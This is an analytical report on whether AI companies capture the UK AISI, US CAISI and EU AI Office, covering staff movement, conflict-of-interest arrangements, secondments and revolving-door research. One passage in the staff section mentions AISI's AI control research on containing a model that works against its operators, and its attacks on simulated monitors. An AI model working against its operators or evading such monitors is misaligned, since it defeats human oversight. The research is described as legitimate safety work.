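# Regulatory capture of AI safety institutes: staff movement, contracts and industry influence at the UK AISI, the US CAISI and the EU AI Office

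## The three bodies, and what capturing them would mean

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steadily redirects the work of the public body that oversees it away from the public interest and towards the industry's own interests. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying industries such as trucking, oil and banking. People now apply it to artificial intelligence because governments have, since 2023, set up bodies to examine the most advanced AI models. The three that matter most here are the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, and the European Union's AI Office. AISI and CAISI test models and do research, while the AI Office enforces a law. All three rely on a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for much of what they know about the models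 and for some of their staff.

### Where the bodies came from and what they can compel

In 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of those three companies at Downing Street. A New York Times report carried by The Indian Express traces AISI back to that meeting. Sunak recalled that the pace of development surprised even the people responsible for it. He announced AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, at a summit at Bletchley Park that November. The official reason, given in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was that most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and no outsider could verify the results. The new institute was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI".

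According to the founding paper, the institute "is not a regulator", exchanges information with companies voluntarily, will not designate any system as safe, and is not responsible for a company's decision to release a model. It remains part of the department that published the paper. The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100, and ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reports a further £120 million from the Chancellor in October 2026.

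The Biden administration founded the American body as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In 2024 NIST launched a consortium alongside it with about 200 industry partners, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The Trump administration has since renamed the institute twice. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and described itself as industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing commercial AI systems.

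CAISI's place in government is less settled than AISI's. Its director resigned after three months, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026), and the Commerce Department gave no reason. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report of 12 October 2026 that the administration plans to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science and cyber advisers.

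Sources differ on CAISI's budget. The Indian Express puts it at about $10 million for 2026, which makes AISI's annual budget nearly nine times as large at the exchange rate used in the article. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says AISI has almost six times the budget and more than three times the staff. By either account, the US, where most of the leading AI companies are based, has a much smaller testing body than the UK.

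The European Commission created the AI Office by a decision of January 2024, a few months before the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, entered into force. The Office is part of the Commission's directorate-general for digital policy and has no independent board. The Commission counted more than 125 staff in 2025, but that figure includes people who work on research funding and support for start-ups as well as those who supervise models. The Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can do many tasks, such as those behind chatbots. A voluntary Code of Practice offers providers one way to show that they comply. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Office's powers to enforce them date from 2 August 2026, so there is very little enforcement to examine yet.

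| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023, under Rishi Sunak | 2023–24, under Joe Biden | January 2024, by Commission decision |
| Place in government | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Money | £66m a year, plus £120m in the Autumn Budget 2026 | About $10m in 2026; somewhat more on Transformer's ratio | Within the Commission's own budget |
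| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total | More than 125 in 2025, across all its tasks |
| Can it demand documents or access to a model? | No | No | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| Can it restrict or recall a model? | No | No | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| Can it fine a company? | No | No | Yes: up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

The Act allows the Office to fine a provider for refusing access to a model as well as for breaking the substantive rules. AISI and CAISI have no comparable power. A Bloomberg column in Mint describes AISI's relations with the companies as voluntary and notes that it has no policing power. The Indian Express reports that AISI's researchers do not learn how companies train their best models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) states that a British bill to make evaluations mandatory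 had not passed by early 2026.

A powerful government can have a weak testing body. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export restrictions on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that CAISI, part of the same department, was only peripherally involved. It seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and its evaluations appear to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. A company that wanted to change the decision would have had more reason to lobby those people than CAISI's staff. So evidence that companies influence a government's AI policy does not by itself show that they have captured its testing institute.

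### What counts as capture

George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) quotes his conclusion that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In Stigler's account, firms want the state to use its power to keep out competitors, fix prices and hand out subsidies, and they offer votes and money in return. They usually prevail over the public because a favourable rule brings large gains to a few companies, while the losses are spread across millions of people, none of whom loses enough to organise. A captured regulator therefore tends to regulate too much, and in the wrong places, to protect the firms already in the market.

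Ernesto Dal Bó's literature review, *Regulatory Capture* (2006), distinguishes a broad and a narrow sense of the term. In the broad sense, capture is any process by which special interests affect what the state does, from taxes to foreign policy. In the narrow sense, it is the process by which a regulated monopoly comes to manipulate the agency that is supposed to control it. The broad sense is too loose for this report because it would cover almost every policy on which anyone lobbied, and the narrow sense is too strict because no AI company is a monopoly and two of the three bodies don't regulate anyone.

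Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), thought that scholars and journalists were finding capture far too easily, often just because an industry had benefited from a rule. In their view, an accuser must define the public interest in terms that others could dispute, then show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. The accuser must also show that the industry intended the move and did something that could plausibly have caused it. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new regime, and weak if the industry's influence makes the regulation less useful but the public still gains from it. The distinction matters for AISI in particular, because someone could find a good deal of company influence there and still conclude that Britain is safer with the institute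 than without it.

The means of capture also vary. Material capture works through gifts, payments and the prospect of a well-paid job. The essay *Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the textbook case of the US Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling when the Deepwater Horizon platform exploded in 2010 and killed eleven workers. A federal investigation found that the agency had accepted meals, gifts and in some cases illegal payments from the companies it regulated, and that its inspection reports were a formality. The Obama administration abolished the agency and split its duties among three successors.

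Cultural capture needs no payment. The legal scholar James Kwak, writing on financial regulation in the same volume as Carpenter, argued that officials lean towards the views of people they identify with, know socially or look up to. This idea is more awkward for the AI institutes, because they need staff who have worked on advanced models and can find them in only a few places. It is also hard to reconcile with the requirement of intent. Suppose an official and a company's safety researcher studied together, read the same papers and agree on which risks matter, and the official then favours tests that suit the company. By the definition at the head of this section, that isn't capture, because no action by the industry produced it. It becomes capture if the company cultivates the relationship to get that result. The official and the researcher may also agree because they are right.

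Definitions of regulatory capture also differ on who can capture a regulator. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) includes "other special interest groups" alongside the regulated industry. Campaigners and philanthropic funders influence AI policy, and governments routinely influence their own agencies, usually with every right to do so. Such influence may be good or bad, but counting it as capture by AI companies would make the accusation impossible to test.

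### The channels that experts named

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest attempt to apply this literature to AI policy. Wei and colleagues count a policy outcome as capture if it goes against the public interest and results from influence that industry exerts through an identifiable mechanism. This excludes bad policies that industry did not influence, and successful lobbying for good ones. They stress that some industry participation is both inevitable and desirable, since companies know things that officials need to know.

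They conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each of 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees were congressional staff past and present, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly American, with three interviews in EU civil society and one in the UK. The authors contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of possible mechanisms, invited additions, and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy at the time. The table has 15 channels in five groups:

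- Personal engagement covers advocacy, which includes lobbying and private meetings (13 interviews), and procedural obstruction, such as stalling a standards committee (1).
- Incentive shaping covers donations and gifts (4), private threats, which the authors set aside as less relevant to the United States, and the revolving door, by which people move between government and industry in either direction.
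- Information capture covers agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and measures officials take seriously (15), information management, meaning selective disclosure (9), and information overload, meaning more paper than officials can read (1).
- Cultural capture covers Kwak's three routes: group identity, relationship networks and status. Status came up in 7 interviews.
- Indirect capture works through intermediaries: academia (10), the media (7), private bodies such as auditors and standards-setters, and public opinion.

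Each of the channels without a figure came up in fewer than seven interviews. They include the revolving door, although it is the most common complaint in press coverage of the institutes. Some interviewees said it was not currently a major issue. Others expected it to become one once rules existed, because whoever wrote the first rules would be very valuable to the companies. One compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were outside the industry.

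The people Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared that rules would be too weak or absent. Only three discussed the outcome Stigler's theory would predict, in which companies use regulation against competitors. One of the three thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run might cost a billion dollars.

Most interviewees did not believe that American AI policy was captured, though many worried about how much influence industry had. The authors caution against declaring it captured while the debate continues. They add that some of the loudest accusations come from companies and investors with interests of their own, and cite research on Boston, where claims that the taxi regulator had been captured helped to legitimise the deregulation of ride-hailing.

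The counts record how many interviews treated a channel as important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. Using a prompt list tends to raise the counts for the channels on it. The sample was not random, and the study limits its conclusions to US policy. The most important limitation is that the interviewees were mainly describing Congress and the White House, at a time when AISI was a few months old and no government was enforcing rules on general-purpose models. No interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak thought bank regulators had identified with banks, but in early 2024 there were hardly any AI regulators. The list of channels is useful for examining the three bodies, though the ranking may not apply to them at all.

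*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a later and broader study, uses a different method to map industry interference and what it calls government complicity. Holyrood's *AI companies adopting playbook of big tobacco and big pharma* reports that attempts to shape how officials think about regulation were among the mechanisms the study found most often, typically through the claim that rules stifle innovation. This fits the prominence of agenda-setting in the earlier interviews. The study catalogues attempts at capture but leaves open how many succeeded, and co-author Zeerak Talat conceded in the same article that the team could not draw a causal relationship between those attempts and the disenfranchisement of citizens.

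### Why AI may be unusually exposed

Metcalf, in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), argues that AI safety rules have enormous potential for capture, which he defines as the powerful using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. Longterm Wiki's summary lists three reasons: the technology is complex, the stakes are high, and a few large firms hold the power. He fears the harm Stigler described, in which safety rules entrench the leading companies and shut out smaller developers.

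Complexity is the reason most relevant to the institutes. An agency that cannot judge a technical claim has to rely on someone else's judgment, and the people best able to judge often work for the company that made the claim. AISI exists partly to end that dependence by hiring people who understand the models. Many of them come from the same companies, however, so this hiring may allow cultural capture.

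The effect of high stakes is more ambiguous. They give companies more reason to spend money on influence, but they also attract scrutiny from journalists, legislators and rival companies, which generally makes capture harder. Industry concentration also has mixed effects. An institute that loses the cooperation of one leading developer can no longer see a large part of the frontier, and the company knows it. But Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, counts the small number of firms as an advantage for government, because it makes frontier development relatively legible to the law without a great expansion of state capacity.

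Metcalf's worry and the one that Wei and colleagues heard most often are opposites, but the same companies could bring about both rules that are too heavy for newcomers and rules that are too light for everybody. Testing bodies whose methods only the largest developers can afford to satisfy would be a sign of the first, and tests that never find anything inconvenient would be a sign of the second.

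### Can anyone capture a body that does not regulate?

On one view, the concept of regulatory capture does not apply to AISI and CAISI. In Stigler's theory, companies compete for the coercive power of the state, and these two bodies have none to offer because they issue no licences and impose no fines. A company that dislikes AISI's questions could also stop answering them, which would be much easier than capturing the institute.

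The objection is right that industry would gain less from capturing these institutes than from capturing a licensing authority, but it would still gain something. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that scientific evidence about an industry's effects can motivate regulation that cuts its profits. It describes cases in which companies targeted the evidence long before any regulator acted, including the soda industry's funding of distracting claims about sugar. The institutes produce this kind of evidence in a government's name.

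The most obvious thing a developer might want from an institute is a favourable finding. Developers publish "system cards", documents that describe a model's abilities and tests, and Transformer notes that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found. Published weaknesses are evidence against capture. But customers also learn from these cards that a government laboratory has examined the product, so a company might prefer that the laboratory examine some things rather than others, or describe its findings more gently.

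Companies can also benefit from delay. AISI released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, The Indian Express reports, and security experts cited them widely. The same findings would have been much less useful six months later. Each month without an AI Office proceeding is a month in which a provider does not have to change anything.

The British government also openly offers AI companies legitimacy. When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced the institute's present name in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers expected it to "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake across the economy". HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also presents spending on AI security as a way to give investors confidence. Companies have noticed this benefit. The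 industry association techUK had asked for more AISI funding in its budget submission, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) calls the extra £120 million "a welcome win". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Bloomberg columnist that AISI would be a good candidate to evaluate companies from the inside. None of this is sinister, since a firm with a safe product gains from a competent and independent tester, and so does the public. It becomes a problem only if the institute's sponsors come to care more about confidence than about testing. Wei and colleagues list among the possible outcomes of capture an agency with two mandates that achieves only one of them.

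The greatest benefit of capturing an institute would be influence on later law. The founding paper of 2023 says that the institute will not determine regulation, but that its research will inform policymaking and provide technical tools for regulation. Whoever helps to decide what counts as a dangerous capability, and how to measure it, also helps to shape any statute that later adopts the measure. Such statutes may come soon. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the British government is examining stronger legal protections. The new Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, has 120 days to recommend a federal response, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*. An institute without powers could therefore be worth capturing now because of the powers that it or a successor may have in two years.

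### Four questions for every case

The definitions above reduce to four questions. A later case, whether a hire, a contract, a meeting or an unpublished report, counts as capture only if it passes all four.

1. **Was there a channel?** A company needs some way to reach the body: a former employee on the staff, a job offer, an agreement on access to models, money, a seat at the drafting table. Public records can often settle this. A channel by itself shows only that capture was possible, and most channels also have an ordinary use.

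2. **Did the body's conduct change?** The change might lie in what it tests, when it reports, how it words a finding, whom it hires or whether it opens a case. To see one, somebody has to know what the body did before, or what a similar body did with the same model. An institute that publishes little makes this hard, and its silence is no evidence in either direction.

3. **Did industry cause the change?** Ministers set budgets and missions, elections replace ministers, and agencies run short of people. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. That is a change of conduct with a known author, and the author is a government. To turn it into capture one would have to show that companies asked for it, and that the asking made a difference.

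4. **Did the public lose by it?** The answer depends on what the public wanted from the body, and people disagree: the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation, although interviewees in 15 of the 17 interviews included the prevention of harm. A fairer yardstick is the job the body was set up to do. For AISI that means asking whether the country is more likely to be taken by surprise. A company may get its way and leave the public no worse off, as when it persuades an institute to drop a badly designed test.

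## Staff who come to the institutes from AI companies

Recruitment is better documented publicly than most channels of influence, because governments often publicise their senior hires' previous employers. The AI Security Institute's website lists a vice-chair who led the governance team at OpenAI and a research director from Google DeepMind, and presents both careers as qualifications. The institute also says its technical staff have experience in industry, academic and nonprofit laboratories, but gives no breakdown.

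### Why the institutes want these people

Few people outside the companies have the necessary skills. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, the Centre for Future Generations called talent the main bottleneck for a body like the AI Office and thought it highly unlikely that the EU institutions already employed a suitable scientist.

Recruits also know how the companies work internally. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who once worked at DeepMind, argued in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* that a regulator needs people who understand how companies train and deploy models when it sets thresholds for computing power or specifies what an auditor must be able to inspect. The UK AISI has a similar need. It claims "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches, but that access seems to have limits, since The Indian Express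 reported that its researchers do not learn how the companies train their best models.

The public bodies cannot match the companies' pay. Transformer found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in the AI Office's job advertisements, while technical staff at the top companies can easily earn seven figures. AISI can pay more than the civil service normally pays, but a researcher who moves there from a leading developer is still likely to take a large pay cut.

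The obvious concern about recruits from AI companies is a financial conflict of interest. AI developers often pay staff partly in shares, and anyone who still owns them could lose money if a government test alarms customers or investors. Selling the shares removes this conflict, and recusal (standing aside from a decision) limits it.

Loyalty to a former employer is harder to deal with. A tester recruited from a company may have to tell former colleagues that their safeguards failed, or judge whether an old manager's explanation is honest. An institute can keep the tester away from that company's models for a year or two, but it then loses the help of the person who knows them best.

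Former company staff may also share their old employers' view of which risks matter, and people rarely notice such a bias in themselves. If everyone on a testing team learned the subject at the same three companies, the team may concentrate on the risks those companies already study and neglect others. To correct this, the institute would have to hire people with other backgrounds, because keeping a former OpenAI employee away from OpenAI's models would not change which risks the team considers important.

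These biases don't always favour the former employer. Someone who left after a quarrel may be too harsh, and a shareholder in one developer gains when its rivals do badly. The people who make the move are also not typical of the companies they leave. Geoffrey Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that market forces constantly push AI companies to choose speed over caution. He had also been uneasy about the idea that safety work inside a company speeds up AI as well as making it safer. Someone who gives up a company salary for reasons like these may well be a tougher tester than a career civil servant.

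### Ian Hogarth's agreement

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, has chaired AISI since June 2023, when it was still a government task force. He then owned shares in several companies that it might have to examine. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), a register from AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), sets out what he and the department's most senior civil servant agreed to do about those shares.

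| Interest | Within AISI's scope, in the department's view? | What Hogarth did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera | Yes | Gave up his shares |
| Stability AI | Yes | Made arrangements under which he gains nothing personally from his shares |
| Faculty, an AI consultancy | No | Gave up his shares anyway |
| Plural, an investment firm | Some of its investments may be | Remains a general partner, but stands aside from its decisions on companies directly within scope |
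| Phasecraft, Unitary, Proxima Fusion, Oriole Networks, Hadash | The register lists no restriction | Keeps his directorships, and chairs Phasecraft |
| Other companies, which the register does not name | No | Nothing required |

Hogarth received the June 2023 price for his shares, whatever they were worth when he sold, so he could not profit from anything that happened after he became chair. He also agreed to take no part in procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share what he learned as chair with his outside businesses.

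The register does not explain the arrangements for Stability AI. The undertaking about Plural makes an exception where Hogarth is a minority passive investor in a collective fund, so he could still hold a small indirect stake in an AI company. The register also omits the names of the companies, Hogarth's or his spouse's, that the department judged irrelevant, so outsiders cannot check that judgment. The department defined relevance narrowly enough to exclude Faculty.

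This version of the register dates from February 2025 and shows Hogarth's term ending that December. AISI's website still lists him as chair, so this version predates his current term. For 2023 to 2025, though, the public agreement removed most of the potential for industry influence through his finances.

Recusal also has a practical limit, because a chair who has to leave the room too often can't do the job. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), its chair, Chi Onwurah MP, raised this about a different official when she asked the AI minister whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to manage.

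### Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind

Hogarth had to declare his interests under a code of conduct for board members of public bodies. AISI's senior technical people joined as staff, and their official profiles list no shareholdings, sales or recusals. The public can't tell whether they had nothing to declare or declared their interests privately.

Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance work until 2023, when she became AISI's chief technology officer. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI, and *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reported that she would divide her time between Downing Street and the institute. She gave up both posts at the end of September 2026 and became AISI's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In the same announcement, the AI minister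 thanked her for building up the institute and for establishing "AI Growth Zones", a scheme to attract data centres. For a year, one person helped both to run the government's testing body and to promote the industry whose products it tests. The government created that conflict, which would have existed even if Leung had never worked for OpenAI.

Pawan Mudigonda, now one of AISI's research directors, was a research scientist at Google DeepMind on the team behind AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to find new algorithms. AISI's profile has no information on when he moved or whether he helps test DeepMind's models.

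Irving has written far more about his move than the others have about theirs. He led one team at OpenAI and another at DeepMind, then joined AISI in April 2024 as a research director and later became chief scientist. In his first few days, colleagues asked him to help word the Seoul commitments, safety promises that AI companies made at a summit that May. He describes this as getting the technical details right, which is what the government had hired him to do. It also meant that he was helping to write promises for DeepMind, which he had recently left.

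Irving published *Reflections on AISI* when he left the institute two years later. He writes that when he left DeepMind, he assumed most of the safety research worth doing belonged inside the companies, which had better access to models and far more computing power. He now calls that "a bad take" and attributes it, "uncharitably", to his "AI lab blinders". Some research is easiest to do inside a company, he writes, and people who work there readily come to think that this is the research that matters. He adds that cultural preferences and "a dose of groupthink" keep the companies' safety teams to a fairly narrow range of strategies.

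This is good first-hand evidence of how cultural capture can begin. A senior official brought an assumption from industry that happened to suit industry, since a government that believed it would leave the most important safety research to the companies. But Irving says he gave up the assumption, and there is little sign that it determined what AISI did. When the institute began its research on AI control, which looks for ways to contain a model that may be working against its operators, no developer had such defences in place, so AISI's researchers had to build simulated ones and attack those. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind.

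Company choices still affect AISI's work, for reasons that have little to do with staff loyalties. Irving notes that developers agree on the details of the threat from misuse of models for biological weapons and have put defences in place, so the institute can concentrate on breaking those defences. It has less to test on loss of control, because developers disagree about the details of that threat. A risk that no company has tried to reduce is therefore harder for AISI to examine.

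### Henry de Zoete and the earlier directors

AISI has not taken its directors from AI developers. DSIT's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence* describes Oliver Ilott, a founding director, as a civil servant who had worked in the prime minister's private office and on Brexit and Covid. Adam Beaumont, a later interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, according to his government biography, *Interim Director*.

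Henry de Zoete replaced Beaumont in August 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reports that he had helped establish the institute. He was Rishi Sunak's adviser on AI at the time and led the British government's work on the Bletchley Park summit, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. In business, he is best known for Look After My Bills, a company that helped households save money.

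The question about de Zoete concerns his investments. When he took a part-time post at DSIT in March 2026, he described himself as an "angel investor in over a hundred start-ups", meaning that he puts his own money into young companies. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) reported that his task was to attract investment and help British technology firms grow. The department would not tell Trendall's publication how many hours he worked, what it paid him, or whether it had advertised the job or considered anyone else, but said that the appointment complied with civil service rules.

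Five months later de Zoete was running AISI. Its profile of him describes him as a leading technology investor but lists none of his investments. He has more than a hundred, so some may well be in companies that build on the models AISI tests or compete with the makers of those models, but that is a guess. The government could use Hogarth's agreement as a template for one that would show whether he has such investments.

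### Staff on loan to the parent department

A company can also lend employees to a government department, sometimes while still paying their salaries, in an arrangement called a secondment. Shone (2026), in *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, reported for the news site openDemocracy that three organisations had placed staff in DSIT. The three, none of which builds the models that AISI tests, were the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank and consultancy; the Ellison Institute of Technology, named after Oracle's founder; and Faculty, a consultancy in which Hogarth once held shares.

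The most prominent case is Laura Gilbert, a senior official who had led the government's AI programme. Shone reported that the Tony Blair Institute hired her and immediately sent her back to her old job, which may have been a loophole in the rules against lobbying former colleagues. Gilbert told openDemocracy that the secondment came from the Ellison Institute, and that she returned to hand over to her replacement while her technical team moved into DSIT. She left again after four months to become the Tony Blair Institute's head of AI.

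Tom Westgarth, a policy adviser at the same institute, spent 11 months in DSIT from November 2024 at his employer's expense. On LinkedIn he claimed a key role in drafting the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's main policy document on AI. In October 2024, Faculty sent a mid-level employee to the department for four months. It had also lent someone to Peter Kyle one day a week for two months during the 2024 election campaign, help that Labour valued at £36,000. Kyle later became the minister in charge of DSIT and therefore of AISI.

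Gilbert's and Westgarth's reported duties did not involve AISI. The government declined to describe the Faculty employee's work, so that person could have worked on AISI, though nothing suggests this. A spokesperson said that ministers "make no apologies" for bringing in expertise from industry and universities, and that the usual propriety and ethics rules apply to people on secondment.

Meta has paid for government staff too, through a $1 million grant to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Horton (2025), in *Meta funds $1 million search for AI talent to boost UK government*, reported that the fellows funded by the grant would join DSIT's Incubator for AI, a team that writes software for civil servants. This work is also quite different from model testing. The secondments matter for AISI mainly because they let outside organisations help shape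 the policy of the department that set its budget and mission. UKTN reports that the government has since scrapped DSIT, although AISI's website still lists the institute as part of it.

### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI researcher who had most recently worked at Anthropic, to direct CAISI. The administration reportedly pushed him out after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites the Washington Post's explanation that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic.

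In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), the Commerce Department gave a milder account, saying it had "decided to move in a different direction". Mitchell's sources said that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department chose Chris Fall instead. The accounts differ on whether Burns had started, but in both he was out within days.

The decision has some merit as a guard against capture. Burns would have gone almost directly from a developer to running the office that tests its models. Fall had spent most of his career in government science, at the Energy Department, the Office of Naval Research and the White House, and had no comparable ties to an AI company.

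The details fit political control better than concern about a conflict of interest. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply chain risk. A rule against conflicts of interest would also have covered Burns's time at OpenAI, but the reported objection concerned only Anthropic. Such a rule could have let him sell shares or stand aside from work on Anthropic's models, but none of these reports mentions an offer of either. Hogarth, who owned shares in Anthropic, kept his post by giving them up.

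Less than a week after Mitchell's report, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the supply chain designation and use Anthropic's newest models. This suggests that the objection to Anthropic depended on how the government's dispute with the company stood at the time. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a government may sensibly buy from a company whose former staff it won't put in charge of testing.

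The White House was also tightening its hold on CAISI at about that time. According to the October report that CNA relayed, the commerce secretary invited two White House officials in about April to help manage the centre. Two former officials, quoted anonymously in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, said the administration has since asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics told AP that the centre might now soften its findings in deference to the technology industry. If that happened, political control would become a route to capture, because a company could influence CAISI through allies in the White House without having any at the centre. But none of these reports suggests that a rival of Anthropic asked for Burns's removal, so on present evidence the case shows a government controlling an appointment.

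### The EU AI Office

Much less is public about the people who enforce the AI Act. Transformer named three recruits in 2025: Jan Brauner, from Oxford and the research organisation RAND; Simon Möller, from Google; and Friederike Grosse-Holz, from AISI. At least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI that year. In 2026 the Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Over 40 of them worked in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Virkkunen's reported answer did not cover their previous employers, and one named recruit from Google is not enough to estimate how many of the others came from AI companies.

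The Office may have fewer former company staff than AISI because it finds them harder to hire. It can recruit only EU citizens, many of the best European researchers have moved to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris, and its hiring takes months. Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, reported that the post of lead scientific adviser was still empty in May 2025 despite dozens of applications, and Transformer found it empty again that autumn. Such vacancies also make the Office more dependent on the companies' explanations.

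The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for about 40 enforcement staff in 2027, devotes several pages to duties and qualifications but only one sentence to conflicts of interest: "The position will be subject to rules on conflicts of interest." The EU's general staff regulations govern the contracts, but the call does not explain what they would require of a candidate who holds shares in a developer or has just left one. The call welcomes candidates with industry backgrounds. Lawyers may count experience gained by advising or representing companies subject to regulation, and the technical profiles include people who have worked on large-scale model training.

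The Commission disclosed more about Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, whom it appointed in 2026 as its envoy for industrial AI. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026) reports that he will suspend his roles on several boards, including those of Google Cloud and the software company C3.ai, until his term ends in March 2027. Haeck's *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (2026) reports that the appointment still drew criticism because Siemens had helped to secure a rollback of the EU's AI rules only weeks earlier. Snabe advises the Commission on industrial policy and has no post in the AI Office, so the public knows more about his outside interests than about those of the officials who can fine Google.

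## Officials who leave for AI companies

An official who tests models for a government can usually find better-paid work at the company that made them. The prospect of such a job could affect the official's work well before any move, because someone who hopes to join a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it. After the move, the company may gain from the official's government contacts and from what the official learned about its competitors.

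### Leniency and strictness

Economists disagree about how the prospect of a company job affects officials. Some argue that officials go easy on a possible employer, either as part of a bargain or to avoid making enemies. Others argue that companies want to hire people who know the rules thoroughly and can spot faults, so ambitious officials do best by being strict. This strictness can also do harm, because officials may favour rules so complicated that companies have to hire an insider to explain them.

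There is good evidence from the US patent office that examiners are more lenient towards firms that later hire them. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. The office assigns applications to examiners within a specialist unit more or less at random, so an examiner can't pick the strongest applications from a favourite firm. They compared how each examiner treated their future employer and other firms, and adjusted for some firms doing better with every examiner. The future employer's applications succeeded about 8.5 percentage points more often, in a sample where 63% of all applications succeeded.

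Examiners were also more lenient toward other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, which might well have offered them a job too, and the leniency was greater in years when firms were hiring many examiners. This suggests that examiners were not just approving applications from a firm they admired and therefore wanted to join. The patents they granted to their future employers also received 21 to 27% fewer citations, which suggests that weaker inventions got through. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern without an explicit deal.

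Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, reached a different result for American bank supervisors. They used a professional networking site to collect the CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for a banking regulator, and compared staff movement with the number of severe enforcement actions, such as cease-and-desist orders, in each state and year. More supervisors left for the private sector when enforcement was heavy, whereas fewer should have left if they were trading leniency for jobs. More people also joined the regulators at such times, as one would expect if supervisors learn new rules in government and later sell that knowledge to banks.

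Lucca and colleagues concede that their test is somewhat naive, because it covers whole agencies and can't rule out favours to particular banks. Their findings are therefore compatible with those of the patent study. A supervisor could be strict with banks in general but lenient with the one she hopes to join, and only a study of individual decisions, like the patent study, would detect that leniency.

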